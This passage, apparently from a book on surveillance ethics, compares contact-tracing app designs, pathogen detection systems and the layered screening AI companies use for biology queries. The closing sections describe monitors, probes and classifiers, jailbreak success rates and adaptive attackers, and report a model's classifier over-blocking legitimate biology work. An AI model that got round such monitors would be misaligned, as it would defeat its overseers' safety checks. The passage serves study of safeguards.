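2. From the day's seed the phone computes a list of random-looking identifiers. It broadcasts one at a time over Bluetooth, in random order, and switches at a fixed interval. With an interval of 15 minutes, it needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 a day. A stranger who receives two of them cannot tell that they came from the same phone.
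3. Phones nearby store each identifier they receive, along with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They store no names or places, and they delete the records after 14 days.
4. If the phone's owner tests positive, the health authority authorizes an upload, and her phone sends a server the seed from the first day on which she may have been infectious. Anyone with that seed can compute her later identifiers but not her earlier ones. Her phone then starts again with a new random seed, so nobody can follow her from then on.
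5. Every other phone downloads the seed, recomputes her identifiers and compares them with the ones it has stored. If it finds enough close and lengthy contact, it warns its owner.

### Who does the matching

In a centralized design, the health authority's server keeps a permanent pseudonym for each user and generates the user's identifiers from it. A user who tests positive uploads the identifiers her phone has received from other people, and the server converts them back into pseudonyms to work out whom to warn. In DP-3T, she uploads only what others need to recognize her own identifiers.

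Each upload to a central server lists the people one patient met, with times. Together, the uploads form a growing map of who meets whom, and Troncoso and colleagues warn that someone could put names to the pseudonyms by comparing it with another such map. Whoever holds the server's keys could also recognize users from Bluetooth signals picked up in the street. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) makes the same objection to PEPP-PT, a European project that favored generating identifiers centrally. According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), several of PEPP-PT's members formed DP-3T as an alternative.

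Apple and Google then jointly published a phone framework that works much like DP-3T. Germany's Corona-Warn-App used it, as *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) describes, and so did the National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales.

| Who learns something | Centralized design | Decentralized design |
|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Whom an infected user met and when, and which users to warn | Random seeds or identifiers of infected users, but not their contacts |
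| A warned user | That she was exposed | That she was exposed and on which day |
| A technically skilled snoop | Possibly which acquaintance was infected | The same, more easily, because the phone shows when the contact happened |
| Police with access to the server | Contacts of infected users, under pseudonyms that the authority can link to people | Seeds or identifiers of infected users |

*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that DP-3T, a decentralized design, protects contacts better than the infected person, and cites the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralization creates new ways to attack privacy. The infected person's seed becomes public, so someone who had left a Bluetooth receiver beside a security camera could match her identifiers to her face. Troncoso and colleagues concede the problem and offer a second version that publishes the identifiers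 only in scrambled form and lets a patient leave out certain times, such as Friday night. But a snoop has to install equipment and can expose only the infected people who pass it, while a central server collects the contacts of every infected user who uploads. The decentralized design is therefore clearly less intrusive for anyone whose main worry is the state.

This left epidemiologists with less data. Troncoso and colleagues originally planned for users to share data with researchers but dropped the idea in May 2020. Nobody can use their server to find where infection is spreading or to check whether patients stay at home. They point out that Bluetooth records would not have shown who infected whom anyway, or revealed infection through surfaces or lingering air. A more serious loss was that researchers had little data to test whether the apps worked.

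### What the NHS app achieved

The NHS app started on September 24, 2020, and had more than 10 million users within days. By the end of the year it had about 13.5 million, or 29 percent of those old enough to use it. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated its effect up to the end of December in a 2021 study in *Nature*. They could not see who had met whom, so they used two indirect methods.

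Researchers used two methods to estimate how many cases the NHS COVID-19 app prevented in England and Wales, which recorded 1.9 million cases in the period. A model based on the number of warnings the app sent each day gave 284,000, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000, according to *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021) by Kendall, a study co-author. A comparison of neighboring local authorities with different shares of app users gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a summary by the NHS pharmacy service SPS, reports that each additional percentage point of users reduced cases by 0.8 percent on the first method and 2.3 percent on the second.

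The second method has a weakness. Cautious people may be more likely both to install an app and to avoid infection, so areas with many users might have had fewer cases without it. An update to the NHS app happens to provide a partial check. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that after the update on October 29, the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, and its estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Differences in caution between areas would not explain a jump at that moment. But England's second lockdown began a week later and may have contributed to the increase.

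Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Their range for cases is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, because several of the inputs are informed guesses. For example, they assume that warned users cut risky contacts by 60 percent before the Delta variant arrived and by 40 percent afterward. They also do not know how many of the people warned had already heard from a human tracer or a friend. Some of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over the app, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Even the lowest estimate is a large benefit for a system that did not tell the government who had met whom. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's exposure notification app prevented up to 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021.

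In the first three months, about 6 percent of the people warned later tested positive. The share actually infected was probably higher, because many had no symptoms and could not get a free laboratory test. In the earlier example of an AI service looking for attackers, fewer than one flag in a thousand was right. A wrong Covid warning kept someone at home for several days, which was tolerable until the warnings became too frequent. In summer 2021 newspapers complained of a "pingdemic", and the number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in June to 10.6 million in September. Kendall and colleagues think the frequent warnings may have caused the drop.

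The evaluation was possible because the app sent anonymous daily counts of users, warnings and positive tests. An AI company that deletes most conversations can keep similar counts of flags, reviews and confirmed cases, if it decides what to count before it starts deleting.

### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether used the centralized design. Phones, or small tokens for people without the app, stored encrypted records for 25 days, and users who tested positive uploaded them to the health ministry. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

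In May 2020 the police asked for TraceTogether data in a murder investigation. On June 8 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, promised that the data were "purely for contact tracing, period" (MustShareNews, *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*). The promise was already false, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code let the police demand any data they needed for a criminal investigation. Balakrishnan said he discovered this only in late October, when a member of the public asked him about murder cases (Mothership, 2021). The public found out on January 4, 2021, when Tan answered a question from a member of parliament (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he "had not thought of" the code.

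The police got no data from their request because the suspect had not installed the app. The government apologized but kept police access. A law of February 2021 limited that access to seven categories of serious offense, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and overrode any other law that allowed more. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. In the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* speech (2021), Tan, the minister of state, said that an officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request and the criminal investigation department would have to approve it. He also rejected calls from several members to let the police use the data for lesser crimes, such as offenses against vulnerable people. Pressure to widen access can come from people with decent motives, and in this case it began before the law passed.

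Balakrishnan said that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people had asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 had joined. These figures are weak evidence that people did not mind, because the government had announced that entry to places such as shopping malls would require TraceTogether, and users who had lost trust could keep the app but disable it. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, notes that migrant workers had even less choice because they needed the app to go to work. Speaking for the opposition in parliament, Lim (2021) argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about police access from the start.

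### Germany, Norway and Australia

Germany had a second widely used app, Luca, which a private company ran. Guests scanned a code at the door of a restaurant or club, and Luca stored their contact details under two layers of encryption, so the venue and the local health office both had to cooperate to read them. German law allowed such data to be used only for contact tracing. In late 2021, the police wanted to find witnesses after a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died. The health office simulated an infection so that the restaurant would release its guest list, and the police obtained the details of 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis for this.

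This case is a warning about the double key that CDC offered for HIV registers, because two keys protect data only if at least one holder will refuse an improper request. Neither the health office nor the restaurant had much reason to refuse the police, and the restaurant had no way to check whether the infection was real. If an AI company gives an outside body a second key to its flagged conversations, that body needs to see the evidence for a request before agreeing to it.

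Norway withdrew its first app, Smittestopp, within two months. The app sent GPS locations and Bluetooth contacts to a central database for both tracing and research. In June 2020 the national data protection authority gave notice that it would ban the processing. It considered the intrusion disproportionate when few people used the app and little virus was circulating. The public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. That December, Norway introduced a new app built on the Apple and Google framework. The regulator applied much the same test as the one set out at the beginning, while the emergency was still going on.

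Australia wrote its restrictions into law within three weeks of launching its centralized app, COVIDSafe. The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for any purpose other than contact tracing, running the system or enforcing the Act itself. The same penalty applied to forcing someone to use the app, for instance as a condition of entering a shop. The Act overrode every existing law that would have allowed other uses, including police powers, and only a later Act that expressly said so could undo this.

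Intelligence agencies picked up some COVIDSafe data while lawfully collecting other material, for example when executing warrants (iTnews, *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*). The Act allowed this if the agencies deleted the data promptly and did not look at it. Their inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted or used the data, according to the *COVIDSafe report November 2021–May 2022* from OAIC, the national privacy regulator.

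COVIDSafe was close to useless. It had 7.9 million registrations, but the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) counts only 792 users who uploaded data after a positive test. Health minister Butler says in *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* that the app cost more than 21 million Australian dollars and found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. Information Age's *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* attributes the failure to technical problems and low use. In a university study of 619 cases from 2020, only 22 percent of the patients were using the app. COVIDSafe had the strictest legal safeguards of any app described here, but it failed the five-part test because it was not effective. Its central database did not by itself make it more useful than the NHS app, but Australia had few cases in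 2020 and many human tracers, so comparing the two countries is not a fair test of the two designs.

### Shutting down and deleting the data

Australia gave up the emergency powers behind its COVIDSafe app fairly quickly, although the Social Science Research Council warns that governments do not easily give up such powers. The minister ended the program on August 16, 2022, and the health department deleted the data within seven weeks. The restrictions protecting the data were automatically repealed that November because no data remained. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, checked the deletion. The department's report says the OAIC found that the department had met all its obligations, but the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* says that it complied with "most aspects" of them.

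Singapore took longer to delete its data. The health ministry stopped uploads in April 2022 and had deleted identifiable tracing data by February 2023, but it kept users' registration details so that it could restart the system if a dangerous new variant appeared. The government announced on February 5, 2024, in MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), that it had deleted everything except the data from the 2020 murder case. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argues that an audit should confirm the deletion, as one did in Australia.

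The police will keep the murder data indefinitely. Balakrishnan said in 2021 that data from criminal investigations would be deleted once court proceedings ended. The government now says that a convicted person may bring a challenge many years later, and that the police may then have to disclose the data. This is a fair reason, but it means that a deletion date does not hold for data that have entered a criminal case. The same will be true of any AI conversation that a company refers to the police.

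### A promise, a statute or a design

Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data had already failed its first test when the minister made it. Any company that tells users it will use their conversations only for safety checks could make the same mistake, because courts or police may already have the power to demand whatever it stores.

Statutes protected the data better than promises did. Singapore's law let police use the data only for serious crimes, and Australia's barred police from using them at all. But fewer than 800 people ever uploaded data to COVIDSafe, so Australian police had little reason to want them. Germany's legal restriction failed in Mainz, where the data were useful and the officials who held them were willing to help the police. Unlike a promise, a statute makes misuse riskier and gives victims a remedy, but it works only if the people with access to the data obey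 it.

DP-3T keeps no central list of contacts, so nobody can hand one over, even if the law permits it. The phones do store some data, and police who seized two of them and could read the stored seeds and identifiers might learn whether the owners had met in the previous two weeks. But they would need both phones and could not search the whole population. The design also limits what an elected government can decide to collect later, even for a good reason. Apple and Google had to approve the data collection in the NHS app, which gave two companies a veto over what a national health service could collect through it.

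Biological misuse detection can copy only part of DP-3T's design, which works because the person who receives the warning usually wants to act on it. Troncoso and colleagues assume that infected users behave responsibly, and they choose not to collect data about everyone to catch the few who don't. Misuse detection exists to find those few. Blocking can follow DP-3T closely, because an automatic filter can refuse a dangerous request without telling anyone else, but referral cannot, because someone other than the user has to learn about the flag. The principle of limiting data collection still applies to everyone the system does not flag, and both private processing of AI conversations and cryptographic screening of DNA orders build on it.

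## Detecting pathogens in air, hospital data and wastewater

Even the most private contact-tracing app needs infected people to report their test results. Other systems look for a pathogen in air or sewage, or for a rise in the number of people who are ill, without relying on any particular person to report anything. They can detect an outbreak regardless of who caused it, even if an attacker used an open-weight model that no company could monitor. If these systems worked well enough, there would be less reason to monitor AI users, people who order DNA, and laboratory staff.

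### How BioWatch turns a filter into an alarm

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died. In 2003 the US government launched BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to give early warning of a larger attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adapted equipment from other air-monitoring work and did little testing first, so it had the network running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015 BioWatch had about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas and a budget of nearly $87 million a year, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

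Each collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A worker then brings the filter to a public health laboratory. Delivery can take four hours, and the analysis can take another eight. An alarm therefore comes 12 to 36 hours after the collector catches the agent. The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. It first runs one test for each of five agents. If one is positive, it runs several more tests aimed at other parts of the same agent's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares an alarm, and a local committee of health officials and first responders decides whether there is any danger.

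Laboratories declared 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. The error rate was very low. Six hundred collectors with one filter a day produce about 219,000 filters a year, so an average of 12 alarms a year means roughly one for every 18,000 filters. But every alarm was false because there were no attacks to detect, which is an extreme case of the base-rate problem.

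The second round of tests did not prevent false alarms because it had the same flaw as the first. Most of the alarms came from tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. A harmless relative lives in the American environment, and its DNA was similar enough to test positive in both rounds. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to check how common that relative was. In 2011 and 2012 DHS replaced the first-round tests with ones that looked for different genetic signatures, and added a second-round test that could tell the harmful species from the harmless ones. There were no more alarms through the end of 2014, although GAO notes that the yearly count had varied before for unexplained reasons. DHS also lowered the number of copying cycles after which a test counts as negative, which reduces false alarms but makes a real agent easier to miss.

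BioWatch intrudes on very few people, but nobody knows whether it would detect a real attack. DHS officials said it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how sensitive it must be to do so. They could not test it by releasing anthrax in a city, so they relied on test chambers and harmless substitutes. They had also not combined the best test results with their computer models of attacks.

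### Why BioWatch is still running

DHS has tried twice to replace BioWatch. It first wanted an automatic "lab-in-a-box" that would report within six hours, but canceled the purchase in April 2014 after difficulties in testing and a finding that the advantages did not justify the cost. The next attempt, BD21, was to use sensors that look for unusual biological material in the air, but GAO's *Biodefense* warns that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a similar signal. DHS then paused BD21 until it could assess what it needed, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

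The original system was therefore still in use in 2026. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice from April, describes the same 24-hour filters and PCR tests in more than 30 metropolitan areas. DHS offered local agencies up to $10 million for work through July 31 and made no firm commitment beyond that date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), Congress had dismantled the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction and divided its programs among other parts of the department. DHS now promises "large investments" in detection. A senior official quoted in Wilkinson's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) says that boxes throughout the New York subway each hold about 16 technologies being tested.

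In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why BioWatch lasted so long. Congress would not pay to improve it, but nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting it down if an attack came. The same incentive applies to any monitoring for rare catastrophes, including the monitoring of AI conversations. Years without a detection could mean that the system is useless or that there was nothing to detect, so its operator never has to admit failure. A fixed review date and a standard set in advance would help.

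An opinion article in The Hill defends BioWatch, arguing that its committees in Seattle were the only setting where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect Covid in the United States. But that benefit came from the meetings, which a city can hold without air samplers.

### Searching hospital records for unusual patterns

Syndromic surveillance looks for sick people instead of the pathogen. Software searches records such as emergency-room visits for symptoms that have suddenly become more common, before doctors have made a diagnosis. The 2001 anthrax letters made this attractive to health departments because inhaled anthrax begins like influenza, and the victims of an attack might go to dozens of hospitals, none with enough cases for its staff to notice an outbreak.

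New York City's health department started one of the first large systems in November 2001. Every day, hospitals sent the department each emergency patient's age, sex, home postal code and main complaint, but not their name. The software sorted the complaints into groups such as fever or vomiting and compared the counts with those of earlier weeks. Richard Heffernan and colleagues at the department reported in 2004 that the system covered 2.5 million visits in its first year, about three-quarters of the city's total. CDC began a national system, BioSense, in 2003, and its successor now receives records from most American emergency departments.

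The health department has to decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm. Suppose an emergency room sees an average of 20 patients a day with fever, and the number varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts). An alarm set at 32 patients will sound falsely on just under 1 percent of days. But a city that follows four groups of symptoms at 40 hospitals makes 160 such comparisons a day, and would get more than one false alarm daily. Setting the alarm at 39 patients reduces this to about one every two months. An attack would then have to send 19 extra patients to a single hospital in one day, instead of 12, to trigger the alarm, so the warning would come later in a growing outbreak. Real counts are harder to work with, since they rise every winter and change with the day of the week.

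Michael Stoto and colleagues at RAND tested detection methods by adding 18 imaginary patients with flu-like symptoms to a Washington hospital's records. When the extra patients arrived over three days, the methods had about an even chance of raising an alarm by the second day. When they arrived over nine days, the chance was still only about even on the ninth day. These methods could therefore easily miss a small or slow attack, and a doctor who recognizes an unusual illness may well detect one sooner.

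These systems do detect ordinary disease. In the first year of New York's system, 95 percent of the fever alarms and 64 percent of the respiratory alarms came when influenza was at its peak. After the blackout of August 2003, the system detected a rise in diarrhea across the city. Melissa Marx and colleagues interviewed patients and linked it to meat and seafood that had probably spoiled in warm refrigerators. They concluded that the outbreak would have gone undetected without the system. Syndromic surveillance has never detected a biological attack, but no large one has occurred in the United States while it has been in use.

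Health departments now use the same records to follow influenza, Covid, drug overdoses and heat illness. This is mission creep, since fear of bioterrorism justified much of the original spending, but it is mostly a good thing. The new uses help the people whose records the department collects, and they rarely require identifying a patient. Routine use also provides evidence of performance that BioWatch lacks, because departments can check each winter whether the system detects a rise in fever.

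As with the HIV registers, the danger is that the data could be used against patients. A health department can usually ask a hospital for the medical chart behind a suspicious entry, so police with the same access could identify the people counted in overdose data. A limit on police access like WHO's would reduce this risk. A ban on using the data for any new purpose would have deprived New York of its influenza warnings while protecting almost nobody.

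### Reading all the genetic material in sewage

PCR detects only the pathogens it is set up to target, and hospital records show an outbreak only after people become ill enough to seek care. Metagenomic sequencing of wastewater could avoid both problems. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sewage sample as millions or billions of short fragments, and software compares them with the sequences of known organisms. To find an unknown pathogen, the software can search for relatives of dangerous viruses, or for any sequence whose share of the sample keeps growing from week to week. It can also search for a known virus joined to genetic material that does not belong there, which may be a sign of engineering.

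The main difficulty is that nearly all the reads come from harmless bacteria and other irrelevant sources. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Microbe*, Simon Grimm and colleagues combined data from four wastewater sequencing projects with estimates of local infections at the time. They estimated that when 1 percent of a population caught the Covid virus in a week, the virus would account for between 0.4 and 240 of every billion reads, depending on the project.

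These figures give a rough estimate of how many people would be infected before anyone noticed. The estimate assumes that a laboratory sequences a billion reads a week, that the number of viral reads is proportional to new infections, and that the outbreak doubles every week, so the total ever infected is twice the latest week's number.

| New infections this week | Infected so far | Viral reads, least sensitive project | Viral reads, most sensitive project |
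|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.4 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.004 | 2.4 |

A few sequencing reads may be enough to recognize a known virus, but recognizing an unfamiliar one takes more. Based on the most sensitive project's results, a laboratory might notice a new virus after about 1 in 500 people had caught it, while the least sensitive project's results suggest it would probably still miss the virus after 1 in 50 had.

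Sequencing more of each sample helps, but the least sensitive project would need about 600 times as many reads as the most sensitive one to find the same amount of virus. A cheaper method is enrichment, which uses molecular bait to pull out the genetic material of listed viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimate that enrichment would make it 24 to 29 times cheaper per year to detect a Covid-like virus before 1 in 10,000 people had caught it. But the bait catches only the listed viruses and their close relatives, so relying on it gives up much of the ability to find something wholly new, which was the main reason to use metagenomics. Wastewater monitoring also works poorly for agents that infected people do not shed in large amounts.

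Better software could get more information from the same sequencing reads. According to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026), DHS chose eight finalists in November 2026 in a contest for algorithms that can find "known, novel and unknown" threats in metagenomic data, and each finalist will receive up to $10,000. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists metagenomic sequencing among the early-warning work the company intends to support. Both are still plans, and neither offers evidence that AI detects outbreaks sooner.

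### How private a pooled sample is

Sewage from a treatment plant that serves a million people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Nobody has to carry a phone or give a name, and a false alarm harms no particular person. However, residents cannot opt out, and their privacy is weaker when fewer people share the sewer.

In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the Covid virus in the sewage of a single dormitory. It tested 311 people there and within days found two who were infected but had no symptoms. The students probably benefited, because the university could isolate two people instead of closing a building. But the same method could direct police to a building where residents use illegal drugs. A health authority can limit this risk by sampling only at large treatment plants unless it has a specific reason to sample a smaller site, and by deciding in advance what it will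 do with a positive result from one.

Metagenomic sequencing adds another risk because it also reads human DNA. David Duffy's group at the University of Florida reported in 2023 that it had recovered human DNA from rivers, footprints in sand and the air of occupied rooms. Some of it was intact enough to show ancestry and variants linked to disease. Identifying one person would be far harder from a city's sewage than from a small building's sample or an office air filter, which contain DNA from fewer people. BioWatch's PCR tests avoid this problem because they copy only the DNA of the listed agents. If DHS switches to sequencing everything on a filter, it will be able to detect more pathogens but will also collect genetic data about passersby.

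Software can recognize most human reads and delete them before anyone stores or shares the data, and the laboratory can destroy the leftover sample on a short schedule. These steps barely weaken outbreak detection.

### Whether early detection can replace monitoring of individuals

These systems are less intrusive than any design that reads conversations or checks customers, but they do not give the same protection because they detect a pathogen only after someone has released it. If they gave the same protection, the necessity condition would rule out the more intrusive measures.

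How much a warning helps depends on the agent. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so by the time a BioWatch laboratory declares an alarm, everyone the cloud will infect may already have inhaled it. Antibiotics can save many of them if treatment starts before they become severely ill. The DHS notice cites an analysis in which many of the people exposed become critically ill within up to two days. If the alarm takes 36 hours, that could leave 12 hours to confirm the result and distribute the drugs. Environmental systems may also miss small attacks. BioWatch's collectors are mostly outdoors and were not built to detect spores in a letter or poison in one household's food.

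Early detection helps much more against a contagious agent than a non-contagious one, because most of the eventual victims are not yet infected. In a city of a million people, a system that detects a virus once 1 in 10,000 have caught it gives warning after 100 infections, while one that needs 1 in 50 gives warning after 20,000. Even 100 infections may be too many to contain if some of those infected have already traveled. A warning also saves lives only if officials act on it and have tests, masks or drugs to distribute.

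These systems therefore reduce how much monitoring of individuals is justified, without making it unnecessary. In the earlier hypothetical, monitoring that cut the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by a tenth saved an average of 100 lives a year. If early detection halved the death toll of such a pandemic, the same monitoring would save only 50 while intruding on privacy just as much. The most intrusive measures, already the hardest to justify, would be the first to fail the proportionality test.

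Environmental detection also works against threats that monitoring individuals would miss, such as natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attackers who avoid company-hosted AI models. A government that wants more protection should therefore consider improving environmental detection before asking companies to store more conversations. But wastewater samples cannot identify who released a virus, so after an attack investigators would immediately want the records of AI companies and DNA suppliers.

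## How AI companies screen conversations about biology

AI companies try to intervene while a user is still asking questions, long before investigators might search the conversations after an attack. A researcher developing a live vaccine might ask a chatbot why her weakened virus grows poorly in the laboratory. Her question is legitimate, but someone trying to grow a dangerous virus could ask almost the same thing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each published partial descriptions of how they handle such messages.

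### The path of one message

Companies combine the layers below in different ways, and an ordinary message goes through only the automatic ones. The last column gives the minimum each layer needs to keep, though a company may keep more.

| Layer | What it examines | Who reads the message | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The conversation | No person | Nothing extra |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | No person | Nothing, or a score |
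| Text classifier | The question, the answer or both | No person | Nothing, or a score |
| Reasoning monitor | The exchange in context | No person | A verdict, and the text if a person may review it |
| Human review | The flagged conversation, sometimes with other activity on the account | Company reviewers | The text, until the review ends |
| Suspension | The evidence against the account | Enforcement staff | The decision and the evidence, in case the user appeals |

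Refusal comes from the model's own training. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer dual-use questions only in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or detailed laboratory troubleshooting. The vaccine researcher might get a list of common reasons for poor growth but no specific advice on fixing hers, and nobody else would learn that she asked. But refusal alone is not reliable, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model to answer when it should not.

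A probe works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes a message. Engineers train the probe on examples of harmful and harmless messages. The simplest kind learns a list of weights w and averages a score over all n tokens, where x(j) is the activation for token j:

score = (1/n) × [w·x(1) + w·x(2) + … + w·x(n)]

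If the probe's score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes were about as accurate as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Simple probes did poorly on long documents, so the team built versions that respond to the strongest signal in the text instead of the average. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect attempts at cyberattacks. The team tested its probes on cyberattacks and expects many of the findings to apply to other kinds of misuse, but it has not shown that the probes work as well for biology.

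A text classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that analyzes the words in a conversation. Anthropic bases its biology classifier on a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write the rules with advice from outside experts, prepare examples that follow the rules, and train the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general model at the time, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology, and tells the user. This "fallback" restricts the user less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer.

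A reasoning monitor is slower because it processes the exchange step by step. OpenAI described one in its July 2025 safety document for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier first picks out exchanges about biology. A reasoning model then identifies which kind of threat, if any, the answer could assist, and determines whether the user may see the answer.

Until this point no person has read the researcher's message. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers further automated review, and human reviewers step in "when needed". The company does not say how many conversations its reviewers read, which anyone judging the intrusion would need to know. They also need to understand biology. OpenAI says that most of the specialists it hires to attack its safeguards may be unable to judge whether an answer about biology is harmful, and an ordinary reviewer would have the same difficulty with a question about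 virus growth.

If reviewers conclude that a user is misusing the model, OpenAI can suspend the account, investigate further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. A mistaken suspension could deprive a researcher of a tool her work depends on. She should be able to appeal to somebody who understands the biology and did not make the first decision.

### Why the cheap check comes first

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and checking each one with a large language model costs one unit, for a total of 100 million units. A probe that costs a ten-thousandth as much per exchange can check them all for 10,000 units. Sending the 2 percent with the least certain probe results to the language model adds 2 million units, which brings the total to about a fiftieth of the cost of checking every exchange with the language model.

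Kramár and colleagues measured a saving of about that size, and their combined system also made fewer errors than the language model alone. The system allows messages that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only those in between to the language model. Because the probe is most reliable at the extremes, the language model checks only the messages where it is likely to improve the result.

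The same arrangement reduces the number of exchanges people read. If people had to review all 2 million uncertain exchanges at five minutes each, the company would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If a reasoning monitor flagged one in a thousand of those exchanges, 21 reviewers could read the resulting 2,000. The savings give companies a commercial reason to adopt a design that also protects privacy.

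The drawback of screening in layers is that later layers cannot catch what the first one misses. If a probe flags 95 percent of dangerous exchanges and the next check flags 95 percent of those, together they catch only about 90 percent. A company can reduce this loss by making the first check more sensitive, though it will then flag more harmless messages too. This takes more computing, but the extra messages go to another automated check and need not reach a person. The automatic layers should therefore be the most sensitive, and the standard of evidence should be strictest just before a human reads anything.

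### How many attempts the checks catch

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested a model with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

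A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a cheaper system in which a probe screens every exchange and a stronger classifier examines the suspicious ones. The system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 percent to computing costs. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. The company had cut wrongful refusals and cost without giving up much protection, which makes it harder for any developer to argue that strong screening must be expensive or block many harmless users. Even so, that refusal rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day on the imaginary service above, nearly all of them mistakes and far too many for people to read.

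OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor for its o3 model on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had produced in about a thousand hours. The monitor would have blocked 305 of them, or 98.7 percent. The company acknowledged that the test did not include attackers who try a different approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

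In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another model released six months later. That much effort would discourage many casual users, and repeated failed attempts give a company more chances to notice the account. But the experts still succeeded, so detection rates from a fixed set of test conversations probably overstate how often these systems would stop a skilled and persistent attacker.

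### Biologists and Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. People who asked about their symptoms or lab results got an answer from the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give malicious users significant help they could not get elsewhere. It expected many false positives but preferred them to delaying the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

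In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Health questions, teaching and some clinical work benefited most. But the company still advises against using Fable models, including the newer Fable 5.2, for professional biology or drug development, because much of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still triggers the fallback. The vaccine researcher would almost certainly be affected.

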